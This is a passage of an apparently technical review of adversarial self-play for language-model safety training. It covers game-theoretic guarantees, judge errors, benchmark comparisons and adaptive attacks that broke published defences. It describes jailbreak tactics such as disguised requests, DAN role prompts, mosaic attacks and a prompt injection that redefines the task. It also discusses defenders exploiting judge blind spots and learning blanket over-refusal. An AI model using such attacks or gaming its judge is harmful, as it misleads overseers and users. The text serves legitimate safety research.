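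Wen and colleagues define a safe reply as one with a reward of at least zero. In MAGIC, a reply meets this definition exactly when the judge labels it harmless, because the harm part of the reward outweighs the refusal part and so decides the sign of the total. A refusal serves as the fallback if the judge never labels refusals harmful.

This proof uses only the condition that the defender responds optimally to each prompt, so it would hold just as well if the attacker wrote prompts at random. Wen and colleagues have proved that a defender that responds optimally to every prompt is safe on every prompt, given a safe fallback and a judge that scores it correctly. But the proof gives no reason to think that training against a learned attacker produces such a defender.

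A language model that samples its words in the usual way also can't reach the equilibrium exactly, because it gives every possible reply at least a tiny probability, including the harmful ones. It can only approach the reply-by-reply guarantee unless the developer excludes improbable words or has the model always choose the most probable one.

### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will converge to one. Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models and approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn.

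Benchmark results suggest that the trained models are still some way from an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, the defender would give no harmful replies to the benchmark's attacks, except where the labels used in training and testing disagree. After Self-RedTeam training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave harmful replies to 48.9% of the WildJailbreak attacks, down from 86.4%. The test took only the most probable reply to each prompt, so averaging over replies can't explain the failures.

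Liu and colleagues point instead to the defender's record during training, where the share of harmless replies settled near 100%. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests, and they take the fact that the results eventually stabilized as a sign of equilibrium. Both measurements use attackers from the same training run as the defender, and scores would also level off if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks. A better check is to train a new attacker against the finished defender and see whether it does better. If it does, the defender was not at equilibrium. Failure would be only weak evidence of equilibrium, since another attacker might still succeed.

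*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares several authors with MAGIC, calls the subgame-perfect equilibrium idealised and describes two ways real training misses it. The attacker may settle on a few kinds of attack that earn high reward, and the defender may forget how to resist older attacks once the attacker has moved on. Yu and colleagues measure the forgetting by replaying attacks that once worked and checking whether they work more often than before. Each problem makes the other worse, because an attacker that uses few kinds of attack trains a narrow defender. To counter this, they store successful attacks and mix them into later batches, so the defender trains partly on a growing set of old prompts.

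### Refusing everything

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) accept Self-RedTeam's theorem but object that a useless defender can satisfy it. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts. A defender that refuses everything earns a reward of 0, the best possible on those prompts. The attacker can't do better either, since the defender refuses every prompt and the reward stays 0. So the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

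La Malfa and colleagues use the term "oracle" for a defender that refuses the harmful prompts and answers all others perfectly. An oracle is also in equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders earn the same average reward, 0, because the attacker never sends the prompts on which they differ.

The objection does not apply to subgame-perfect equilibria. If a harmless prompt has a good answer worth more than 0, a defender that refuses the prompt is not responding optimally, so MAGIC's definition excludes that defender. Training may still produce such a defender, because it improves only on prompts it receives or on prompts similar enough for the learning to generalize.

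Self-play addresses this in practice by making the defender lose when it refuses a harmless prompt and by starting the game from both harmful and harmless seeds, as Jaques explained in the talk. The attacker therefore can't use only harmful prompts. With MAGIC's reward amounts and equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, a defender that always refuses earns 1.5 on the harmful half and 0.5 on the harmless half, for an average of 1.0, while a perfect defender earns 1.5.

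This rules out blanket refusal as the best strategy for a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the attacker disguises both kinds well enough, the defender may still do better by refusing. Let $q$ be the chance that an ambiguous prompt is harmful. Under MAGIC's reward values, refusing earns $0.5 + q$ on average and answering earns $1.5 - 3q$, if the judge catches every harmful answer. Refusing earns more reward whenever $q$ is above 25%. If half the seeds are harmful, a perfect disguise puts $q$ at 50%. So some over-refusal may be a sensible response to the reward.

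Liu and colleagues' account of how the theorem applies to their actual training has a gap. They treat the rule against refusing harmless prompts as a restriction on which defenders may play, and state that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the first step of the proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which the restriction forbids. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one. But training is supposed to determine whether a model can do that with disguised prompts. The original proof works if refusing a harmless prompt is penalized rather than forbidden, and the penalty is no larger than the defender's gain for being harmless.

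The measured results are better than the objection might suggest. Jaques reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and a 5% increase in refusals. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen answered 94.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which look dangerous but aren't, before training and 96.0% afterwards. The worst case was a Llama model whose refusals had been removed beforehand. Its compliance with harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks fell from 99.2% to 80.6%, which is a real loss but far from refusing everything.

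Several of the critics later wrote *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) with two of Self-RedTeam's authors. The paper proves that refusing everything is an optimal strategy in a game with only malicious users. It proposes instead to look for the defender that is most helpful in the worst case, among those that never fail on safety. The theorem then covers usefulness too, although this is a demanding target for a real model.

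### Shared weights and separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection concerns self-play with a single set of weights. For one exchange, the training update points in the direction

$$r(y_A, y_D)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big],$$

where each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ term is the change in the weights that makes the given text more probable. If the reply is safe and $r$ is positive, the update makes the reply more probable and the attack prompt less probable. If the reply is harmful, it does the reverse. Both changes affect the same weights. La Malfa and colleagues argue that they interfere, and that the model ends up consistent with itself instead of producing strong attacks and a strong defence.

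Part of this would happen with two models as well, since any attacker learns to drop prompts that fail. What sharing adds is that a lesson for the defender also changes the prompts the attacker writes. To a first approximation, a defender update of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's objective by

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J_A,\ \nabla_\theta J_D \rangle,$$

where $J_A$ and $J_D$ are the two objectives and the brackets denote an inner product, which is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. If each gradient covers only the text that its own role wrote, as in the update above, the two could also be nearly at right angles, and then the roles would hardly disturb each other. The algebra doesn't settle which of these happens. The two roles work under different instructions, and a large model may have enough capacity to keep them apart. *Be Your Own Red Teamer*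 (2026) describes another self-play system with shared weights and presents the opposing pulls as an advantage, on the grounds that they force the model to become good at both attack and defence.

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, one for each role. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, their largest adapters add about 2% more weights. The table gives their results as percentages. DAN is a collection of prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character.

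| Model | Training | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 24.1 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 96.0 |
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 15.6 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 93.2 |
| 3B | ABS | 8.8 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 95.2 |
| 7B | None | 23.4 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 91.2 |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 15.6 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 88.8 |
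| 7B | ABS | 15.6 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 88.4 |
| 14B | None | 11.9 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 98.4 |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 5.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 96.8 |
| 14B | ABS | 9.3 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 96.8 |

Separate adapters were clearly better than shared weights for the smallest model and about equal for the middle one. For the largest, the shared-weights defender did better on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. It would explain this pattern if small models struggle to keep the attacker and defender roles separate and larger ones don't, but three model sizes are weak evidence.

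The comparison also changes two things at once, since Self-RedTeam retrains all the weights and ABS retrains very few. Training both roles in one shared adapter would be a cleaner control, though some adapter runs collapsed into nonsense, typically a string of exclamation marks.

There is better evidence that separation produces a stronger attacker. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite and tested the results on the original Qwen. Self-RedTeam's 3B and 7B attackers succeeded 18% and 9% of the time, and ABS's succeeded 35% and 24% of the time. When each method's attacker faced the other's defender, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, and ABS's succeeded 17% and 18% of the time. With 100 requests the exact figures are uncertain, but the gaps are probably too large to be chance. At 7B, though, ABS's defender was only about as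 good as Self-RedTeam's, even though it had trained against an attacker more than twice as successful against the original model. Separation was meant to restore the pressure on the defender, but that doesn't seem to be enough to improve it.

### Guarantees about the judge's score

Every result so far is about $r$, which in practice comes from a judge. The theorems would still hold if the judge were wrong about half of all replies, but "safe" would then mean only that the judge had labelled a reply safe.

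The game below is invented for illustration. It uses Liu and colleagues' scale, which gives −1 for a reply judged harmful, 0 for a refusal and +1 for a reply judged safe and helpful. The judge makes two mistakes. It misses a harmful answer written in an unusual style, and it flags a useful answer to a harmless question because the answer contains alarming words.

| Request | Reply | Really harmful? | Judge's verdict | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
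|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | No | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer, plain style | Yes | Harmful | −1 | +1 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer, unusual style | Yes | Safe and helpful | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Refusal | No | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Useful answer, alarming words | No | Harmful | −1 | +1 |

The attacker earns as much from the false alarm in the last row as from the real success in the second, so training pushes it toward whichever is easier to get. It loses a point when the judge misses a harmful answer, so training also steers it away from prompts that draw such answers. The defender, however, does best on the harmful request by giving a harmful answer that the judge misses.

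In equilibrium, the defender gives the harmful answer to the harmful request in the unusual style and earns +1. It refuses the harmless request, because that earns 0 rather than −1. The attacker prefers to hold the defender to 0, so it always sends the harmless request. No player can improve, and the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. The defender's rewards are +1 and 0, so it satisfies both theorems even though it helps with the harmful request and refuses the harmless one.

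Real reward formulas differ in how strongly they favour harmful answers that the judge misses. Under MAGIC's refusal term, such an answer on a harmful seed earns less than a plain refusal unless the judge also mistakes it for a refusal. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's disguise can lead the judge to label both the rewritten prompt and the harmful answer harmless. The answer then gets full marks from the harm and refusal terms, while a refusal would lose the defender points. In AdvGame, a harmful answer would score higher than a refusal if the judge took it for safe information on a related subject.

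Harmful replies that the judge misses can become a larger share of the remaining harm even if the defender never learns to seek them out. Suppose an untrained defender gives 400 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts and the judge catches 380 of them. Training replaces all 380 with refusals. The judge now reports no harm, although 20 harmful replies remain. Its catch rate has fallen from 95% to zero, so the rate before training doesn't predict the rate afterwards. Unless the attacker's reward includes some other source of information about harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting those 20 replies.

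A judge can also rate every exchange correctly and still miss the harm. *Reflections and Fragments* describes mosaic attacks, which split a harmful task into questions that are each harmless alone. Answering the same question may be useful in one conversation and complete the harmful task in another. A defender that sees only the current message must treat the two alike, so it either helps with the harmful task in the second or refuses a useful question in the first. Looking back over a fixed number of messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the message that reveals the harm may be further back. In the Self-RedTeam and MAGIC theorems, each rating covers one prompt and one reply, so the theorems don't cover this kind of harm.

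### What training on a fixed suite can guarantee

Liu and colleagues write that holding either player fixed nullifies the safety guarantee. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that training on collected attacks hardens a model only against those attacks. Both are right that the guarantee no longer covers all prompts, but it can still cover the prompts used in training. If a developer trains on a fixed suite until no change to the defender's replies would raise its reward, MAGIC's argument still applies, but only to prompts in the suite, and it guarantees that every reply to them earns a reward of at least zero.

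When a judge supplies the reward, the fixed-suite result is also about the judge's score. But a fixed suite has no attacker that earns points by provoking false alarms, and people can check the labels on the prompts before training starts. They can also write example answers for the defender to imitate, which removes the judge from training. That is hardly possible with co-training, because nobody knows in advance what the attacker will write.

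Developers can also test a defender on new prompts from the same source as the suite. If it answers 1,000 of them without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that source is below about 0.3%. This claim is limited because a determined attacker won't pick prompts at random from that source. But people can read 1,000 replies, so the claim can be about harm itself, as far as they can recognise it. The same test works for a co-trained defender. Until someone shows that a training run has come close to equilibrium, these tests and fresh attacks on the finished model are the main evidence for either kind of training.

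## Controlled comparisons of learned and fixed attackers

Researchers can test whether a learning attacker helps by training two defenders from the same model, with the same judge and reward, and changing only the attacker. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC each report roughly this experiment, but their baselines range from a stored dataset to a frozen attacker that can already disguise requests. On WildJailbreak, a test all three use, the benefit of co-training in percentage points shrinks as the baseline gets stronger, and it disappears when the baseline is training against MAGIC's frozen attacker.

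### Self-play against a stored dataset

Liu and colleagues describe their baseline as reinforcement learning on a static attack dataset, but the baseline defender probably never saw a disguised request in training, which makes the baseline close to training with no attacks. The dataset, WildJailbreak, contains plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, and disguised versions of both. They took 26,000 training prompts from the plain parts and kept the disguised parts for testing. In self-play the attacker rewrites half of the training prompts, while the baseline uses them all unchanged.

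With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the baseline defender gave harmful replies to 51.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, and the self-play defender to 27.2%. Both had also become much worse at ordinary conversation. Mixing in ordinary chat examples, as described earlier, repaired this but narrowed the gap, with harmful reply rates of 50.5% for the baseline and 37.2% for self-play. The second comparison matters more to a developer, who would not want to release the damaged models. The table shows this comparison for all five models, in percentages.

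| Defender | WildJailbreak ASR, stored data | WildJailbreak ASR, self-play | DAN ASR, stored data | DAN ASR, self-play | Disguised harmless requests answered, stored data | Disguised harmless requests answered, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
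| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for every model. On DAN, the two methods did equally well, except for the Llama model without refusals. On HarmBench's stored attacks, self-play lowered the rate from 8.4% to 6.4% for the largest Qwen but made almost no difference for the 7-billion-parameter one (15.9% and 16.1%). One likely reason self-play helped more on WildJailbreak than on DAN is that WildJailbreak's disguised prompts are synthetic rewrites of plain requests, and a self-play attacker produces similar prompts from seeds in the same dataset. The DAN prompts came from internet users and look quite different.

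The self-play defenders also refused more harmless requests, so part of their lower ASR could be general caution. This can't explain much for the largest Qwen, where harmful replies fell by 13.3 points and compliance with harmless requests by only 1.9. The Llama model without refusals is less clear, because harmful replies fell by 19.2 points and compliance by 8.8. Across eight checkpoints of that self-play defender, the standard deviation was 8.1 points for harmful replies and 7.1 for compliance. Its drop in harmful replies is more than twice the standard deviation, but the ordinary Llama's gap of 4.5 points would be within one standard deviation if that model varies as much.

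In the comparison for the largest Qwen, Liu and colleagues report a further 17.33% improvement in safety. The figure matches the average of the relative changes on 11 tests, which can be misleading when the rates are tiny. On one set of plain harmful requests, harmful replies fell from 0.3% to 0.0%, which counts as a 100% improvement and contributes about 9 of the 17 points.

The attackers were sometimes poor. Liu and colleagues sampled several thousand rewrites from each model, and the Llama attacker refused to write 25% of them, while the Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or less. Self-play without the chat examples still cut the Llama defender's WildJailbreak rate from 34.5% to 14.0%. Perhaps some exposure to disguised requests is enough, and the attacker's skill matters less. But the same defender's compliance with disguised harmless requests fell from 95.2% to 85.2%, so some of the gain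 may come from the same tendency to refuse that the attacker showed.

### An attacker that never learns to attack

Paulus and colleagues used a baseline that removes one of these doubts. Their fixed attacker learns only the output format but still writes new disguises throughout training, so the baseline defender gets plenty of practice against disguised requests. The table gives percentage attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

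| Test | No safety training beyond the original | Format-only attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, stored attacks | 31.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |

The format-only attacker accounts for most of the improvement, with about 99% of the total drop on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. On HarmBench both rates are near 5%, so they could differ only slightly. On WildJailbreak the learning attacker halved the remaining failures, which would matter to a developer. The two defenders were about equally useful, scoring within a point of each other on the tests of instruction following and open-ended answers.

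Paulus and colleagues conclude that training the attacker makes the attacks more varied and challenging, which makes the defender more robust. This is plausible, but they report only one figure for each arm. In AdvGRPO, scores from three runs of the same recipe had standard deviations of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. If AdvGame's results vary as much from run to run, gaps of 8.1 and 4.7 points between single runs could be due to chance.

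Two other parts of the recipe mattered more than training the attacker. With a learning attacker, the WildJailbreak rate was 49.5% without the running average of the weights, and 30.8% with a judge that scored replies one at a time. Keeping both parts and never training the attacker would have worked better than training the attacker and dropping either part.

This is surprising given how much attackers improve with training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the model that AdvGame uses as its attacker, against GPT-4.1. Its single-message attacks succeeded on 29.0% of HarmBench requests before training and 69.5% after. The target and the instructions differ from AdvGame's, so these rates don't apply directly to AdvGame. Still, a small defender seems able to learn most of what it learns from an attacker that starts out weak.

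### A frozen attacker with prior training

Wen and colleagues used the hardest baseline, a frozen attacker that had already been trained to rewrite requests. They also trained a defender on plain requests alone. All figures in the table are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Harmful replies on WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval wins |
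|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Full co-training | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The co-trained defender gave 7.1 more harmful replies per hundred attacks than the one trained against a frozen attacker, but it wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts: 5.2 fewer per hundred disguised requests and 13.3 fewer per hundred XSTest prompts. Which defender is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a deployed model met harmful and harmless prompts like WildJailbreak's in equal numbers, co-training would be the better choice only if a harmful reply were less than about three-quarters as bad as a wrongful refusal. With XSTest's harmless prompts instead, the threshold rises to about 1.9 times as bad. Many developers would consider a seriously harmful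 reply far worse than that, but most real traffic is harmless, which favours the co-trained model.

The co-trained model's better AlpacaEval score is weaker evidence, because training on ordinary chat examples may produce the same gain without co-training. In Self-RedTeam, such examples restored most of the lost quality whether or not an attacker took part. Neither of Wen and colleagues' defenders trained on ordinary chat examples.

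A difference in the amount of training might also explain the result. MAGIC's two models take turns, so half of a co-training run is spent training the attacker. A frozen-attacker run of the same total length would give its defender twice as many updates, with no drift penalty to keep it near the original model. More training of this kind could by itself produce the pattern in the table: fewer harmful replies, more wrongful refusals and worse conversation. A fair test would give both defenders the same number of updates.

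The row for plain requests makes comparison between papers look even less safe. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on what seem to have been plain WildJailbreak requests, with no attacker. Their defender gave harmful replies to 59.4% of the disguised harmful requests and answered 98.5% of the disguised harmless ones. The corresponding figures for Wen and colleagues were 12.7% and 49.6%. The two teams used different algorithms, drift penalties, and judges, both in training and in testing, and the untrained model's ASR differs by 16 points between them. Wen and colleagues mention only harmful requests when they describe this arm, which might account for the heavy over-refusal. The harmful-reply rates of these two nominally similar baselines differ by 47 points, while the largest effect of a learning attacker on this model in either paper is 28 points.

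### Stronger attackers and head starts

Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the learning attacker's capability but did not include a frozen attacker for comparison. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender against attackers of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded less often against the defender trained with the larger attacker on HarmBench (4.7% versus 8.1%) and WildJailbreak (21.2% versus 31.7%), and about as often on DAN (24.0% versus 25.7%).

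These were single runs. Given the standard deviation of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak mentioned above, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about $5.4\sqrt{2} \approx 7.6$ points, so the observed gap of 10.5 points is about 1.4 standard deviations. The HarmBench gap is about 2 standard deviations. The results suggest that training against stronger attackers produces better defenders, but a few more runs could change that.

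The evidence for giving the attacker a head start is similar. Besides the HarmBench and WildJailbreak results described earlier, removing the head start raised the DAN rate from 22.9% to 29.4%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points in each arm. For WildJailbreak, the difference between means is only about one standard error. The arms also weren't quite equal in compute. Both had 300 steps of co-training, but the arm with the head start also had up to 200 steps of earlier attacker-only training.

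Attacker strength may affect over-refusal as much as attack success. In AdvGame, the Llama defender's compliance with disguised harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while the Qwen defender's fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the Llama attacker, which they think is too weak to write convincing harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so the defender gets little practice at recognising them. They note that Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap between the two model families. But they paired each defender with an attacker from its own family, so the cause could equally be that Llama defenders are more inclined to refuse. Training a Llama defender against the Qwen attacker would separate the two explanations.

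MAGIC's weaker attacker also produced a defender that refused too much, which supports the finding of Paulus and colleagues. AdvGRPO seems to contradict it, since its stronger attacker lowered the defender's compliance with disguised harmless requests from 95.6% to 88.8%. This is probably because AdvGRPO's attacker disguises only harmful requests, so a better attacker teaches the defender to distrust disguised requests without showing it any harmless ones. In AdvGame and MAGIC, the attacker works on both kinds of request, so a better attacker gives the defender harder examples of both.

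### Whether the attacks stay varied

A learning attacker could be a worse teacher than a frozen one if it settles on a single trick. Liu and colleagues compared a self-play attacker with one trained against a defender that never changed. They sampled about 250 attacks from each and had GPT-4o assign every attack to one of 35 tactics. If $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $k$, the effective number of tactics is

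$$2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

An attacker that divides its prompts evenly among five tactics scores 5. The attacker trained against the unchanging defender scored 1.9, because 86.3% of its attacks embedded the request in a detailed narrative. The self-play attacker scored 4.6, and its most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of its attacks. A tactic that works against an unchanging defender keeps working, so training doesn't push the attacker to switch to another.

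On another measure, which compares the meanings of the attacks, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those from the attacker trained alone. Much of that gap arose because the latter's attacks lost variety during training. The self-play attacks were only 4.1% more diverse than the untrained model's, so self-play may do more to preserve variety than to create it.

Liu and colleagues also argue that self-play finds new kinds of attack, because its attacks have high perplexity under the original model, meaning that the model assigns them low probability. Their main text compares a perplexity of 24.74 for self-play attacks with 8.62 for the attacker trained alone, but their appendix gives 8.62 as the figure for the untrained model's own attacks. If the appendix is right, the comparison shows that training changed the attacks, as any effective training would, but it is not evidence that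 a learning defender caused the change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen GPT-4.1 and report that the attacks lost their variety, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for a fixed defender. The attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the same narrowness in co-training explains why their defender did poorly on DAN. They stop training the defender once the attack score levels off, because they expect further training to fit the defender to the attacker's few strategies.

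Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to make the attacks more diverse. The first adds a bonus when the attacker's choice of its first five tokens (words or parts of words) becomes too predictable. This raised a measure of semantic diversity from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a somewhat larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. The second rebalances the training updates to keep the randomness of the attacker's word choice steady over time, and it didn't change diversity or success much. In both cases the wording varied more than the strategy did. They suggest rewarding strategies that the attacker hasn't used recently.

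It is unclear how much attack variety helps the defender. In Self-RedTeam, attackers without hidden reasoning wrote the least varied attacks. Yet with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time against the defender from this version, compared with 51.0% for ordinary self-play without chat examples. This defender also answered fewer disguised harmless requests, 89.2% compared with 94.8%. Training on narrow attacks may make a defender more likely to refuse any unusual request, which looks like robustness if one measures only attack success. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the defender also lost its hidden reasoning.

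### Safety Self-Play and the replay of old failures

Variety does not stop a defender from forgetting older attacks, the problem that Yu and colleagues tackled by storing successful ones. Safety Self-Play, the shared-weights system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, stores the failures of both roles and returns to them. A judge rates each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The attacker's reward is $(\text{score}-1)/4$ and the defender's is $(5-\text{score})/4$, so the two always add up to 1. If the defender does badly, its attack prompt goes into a pool. If the attacker does badly, the original request goes into another. Each stored item $i$ then has a priority

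$$(1 - \bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the reward from the latest attempt, $n_i$ the number of replays so far, $N$ the size of the pool, and $c$ a constant that controls how much the system favours neglected items. With $c = 0.5$ and 1,000 items, a prompt that the defender still fails completely after nine replays has a priority of 1.42. A prompt with a reward of 0.25 that has never come up again has 2.06, so it goes first. Items leave the pool once their reward passes a threshold.

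According to its abstract, Safety Self-Play significantly outperforms baselines trained on static adversarial datasets. On DAN prompts, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 92.4% of the time without a defence and 1.3% of the time after Safety Self-Play. The success rate was 18.4% after the pooled-prompt training of Mazeika and colleagues, and 8.5% after the round-by-round co-training of Ge and colleagues. This order is consistent with more adaptive training working better, but the methods differ in much more than the attacker.

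The baselines may not be reliable either. CircuitBreakers, a defence that uses no attacker model, cut the DAN rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 92.4% to 4.2% in this comparison. When Liu and colleagues tested CircuitBreakers on the same model, the rate fell only from 39.0% to 36.3%. When two teams' results for the same defence differ this much, one team's ranking of ten defences can't settle how much a learning attacker helps.

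Safety Self-Play also raises a concern about over-refusal, because it trains on 5,000 harmful requests and its judge gives the best score to a refusal. A defender that refused everything would therefore score perfectly in training, and it would also rank first in the main comparison, which lists only attack success rates.

### Compute, data and model size

Self-play took 44–48% longer to train, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a 50% increase in training samples. That increase fits the design, because the attacker rewrites half of the prompts and so adds one attack for every two defender replies. The defenders in both arms probably answered about the same number of prompts, though the shared weights received more training in self-play. With the chat examples included, the two arms took almost the same time on Llama, but self-play still took 15% longer on Qwen.

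The developer could have used that extra time to generate and store a large set of disguised prompts for the fixed baseline, which would have made it much stronger. A longer run on the same plain requests might not have helped, since the defender soon answered nearly all of them safely.

Training compute differs far more between systems than within them. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours or 1,000 steps on 16 GPUs, which is at most 768 GPU-hours. A Self-RedTeam run took 8 to 16 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU. Paulus and colleagues found that AdvGame's defender gives harmful replies to 8.5% of WildJailbreak attacks and Self-RedTeam's to 41.1%. AdvGame may have used about 50 times as much compute or more, which could explain part of the difference. It also trained with a much larger judge.

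All of these defenders have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Training small models takes less compute, which makes it practical to train several versions that differ in one respect. This is the main strength of these experiments, because a gap that persists over repeated runs can be attributed to the attacker. It is harder to say how large the gap would be for a much bigger model. In Self-RedTeam with chat examples, self-play lowered the WildJailbreak rate by 18%, 14% and 26% for Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, relative to the baseline. These three results show no steady trend with size, so they are a poor basis for extrapolation. A large company would also start from a far better collection of stored attacks than 26,000 plain requests.

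An experiment that takes fairly little compute could measure how much the attacker's adaptation helps the defender. Researchers would save every prompt the attacker wrote during one co-training run, then train a fresh copy of the starting defender on those prompts in the same order, with the same number of updates. Both defenders would see identical attacks, but only the co-trained defender would have faced an attacker that was adapting to that defender's weaknesses. If the fresh copy were equally robust, developers could run co-training once and reuse its attacks as a fixed suite for similar models.

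## Tests with attacks not used in training

Most benchmark scores for co-trained defenders come from stored prompts, and a defender can do well on those while still being easy to break. One reason is that stored attacks usually target some other model. The HarmBench attacks that Liu and colleagues use come from 15 methods, ten of which tune each prompt to a particular older model, such as Llama 2 or Vicuna. A prompt tuned to one model may fail on another. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks that had beaten one model on the other eight. Some failed because the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each model.

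An attacker who adapts to the defender can also make many attempts. If a defender fails on 1% of prompts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each refusal. OpenAI researchers compared independent attempts with attempts by an attacker that saw its earlier results. With the same number of queries, the attacker that saw its earlier results broke more of the test cases, and its advantage was largest when it had many queries.

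### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based program uses the defender's own weights to work out which changes to the prompt would help most.
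- A model trained by reinforcement learning makes five attempts per session, seeing the defender's output and a score after each, and updates its weights across 32 sessions.
- A search program has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
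| Training on a collection of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of stored attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. On a set of scenarios that both the search program and the human attackers attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

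Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work in each case and did not tightly limit computing power, so their results show that these defences can be broken, but not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the high success rates.

Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector, is the closest of the 12 defenses to co-training. Its developers trained it with a minimax objective to catch injections designed to evade it. The reinforcement-learning attacker still evaded it every time. One successful injection redefined the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it.

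Nasr and colleagues argue from work on images that adversarial training produces real robustness only when the training loop keeps optimising the attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack it uses. If they are right, co-training with an attacker should work better than training on a fixed suite of attacks, but should still leave the model vulnerable to other kinds. None of the 12 defences they retested was a chat model trained against a learning attacker, so the results don't show how Self-RedTeam, AdvGame or MAGIC would fare against the same effort.

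### Readable attacks in a single message

The developers of those three systems used standard attack programs instead. These programs adjust to the defender's replies, but nobody redesigned them to exploit the way the defender had learned. A determined attacker would probably do better, so the success rates are best read as lower bounds. Four of the programs write readable text:

- In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites a request, reads the defender's reply and tries again.
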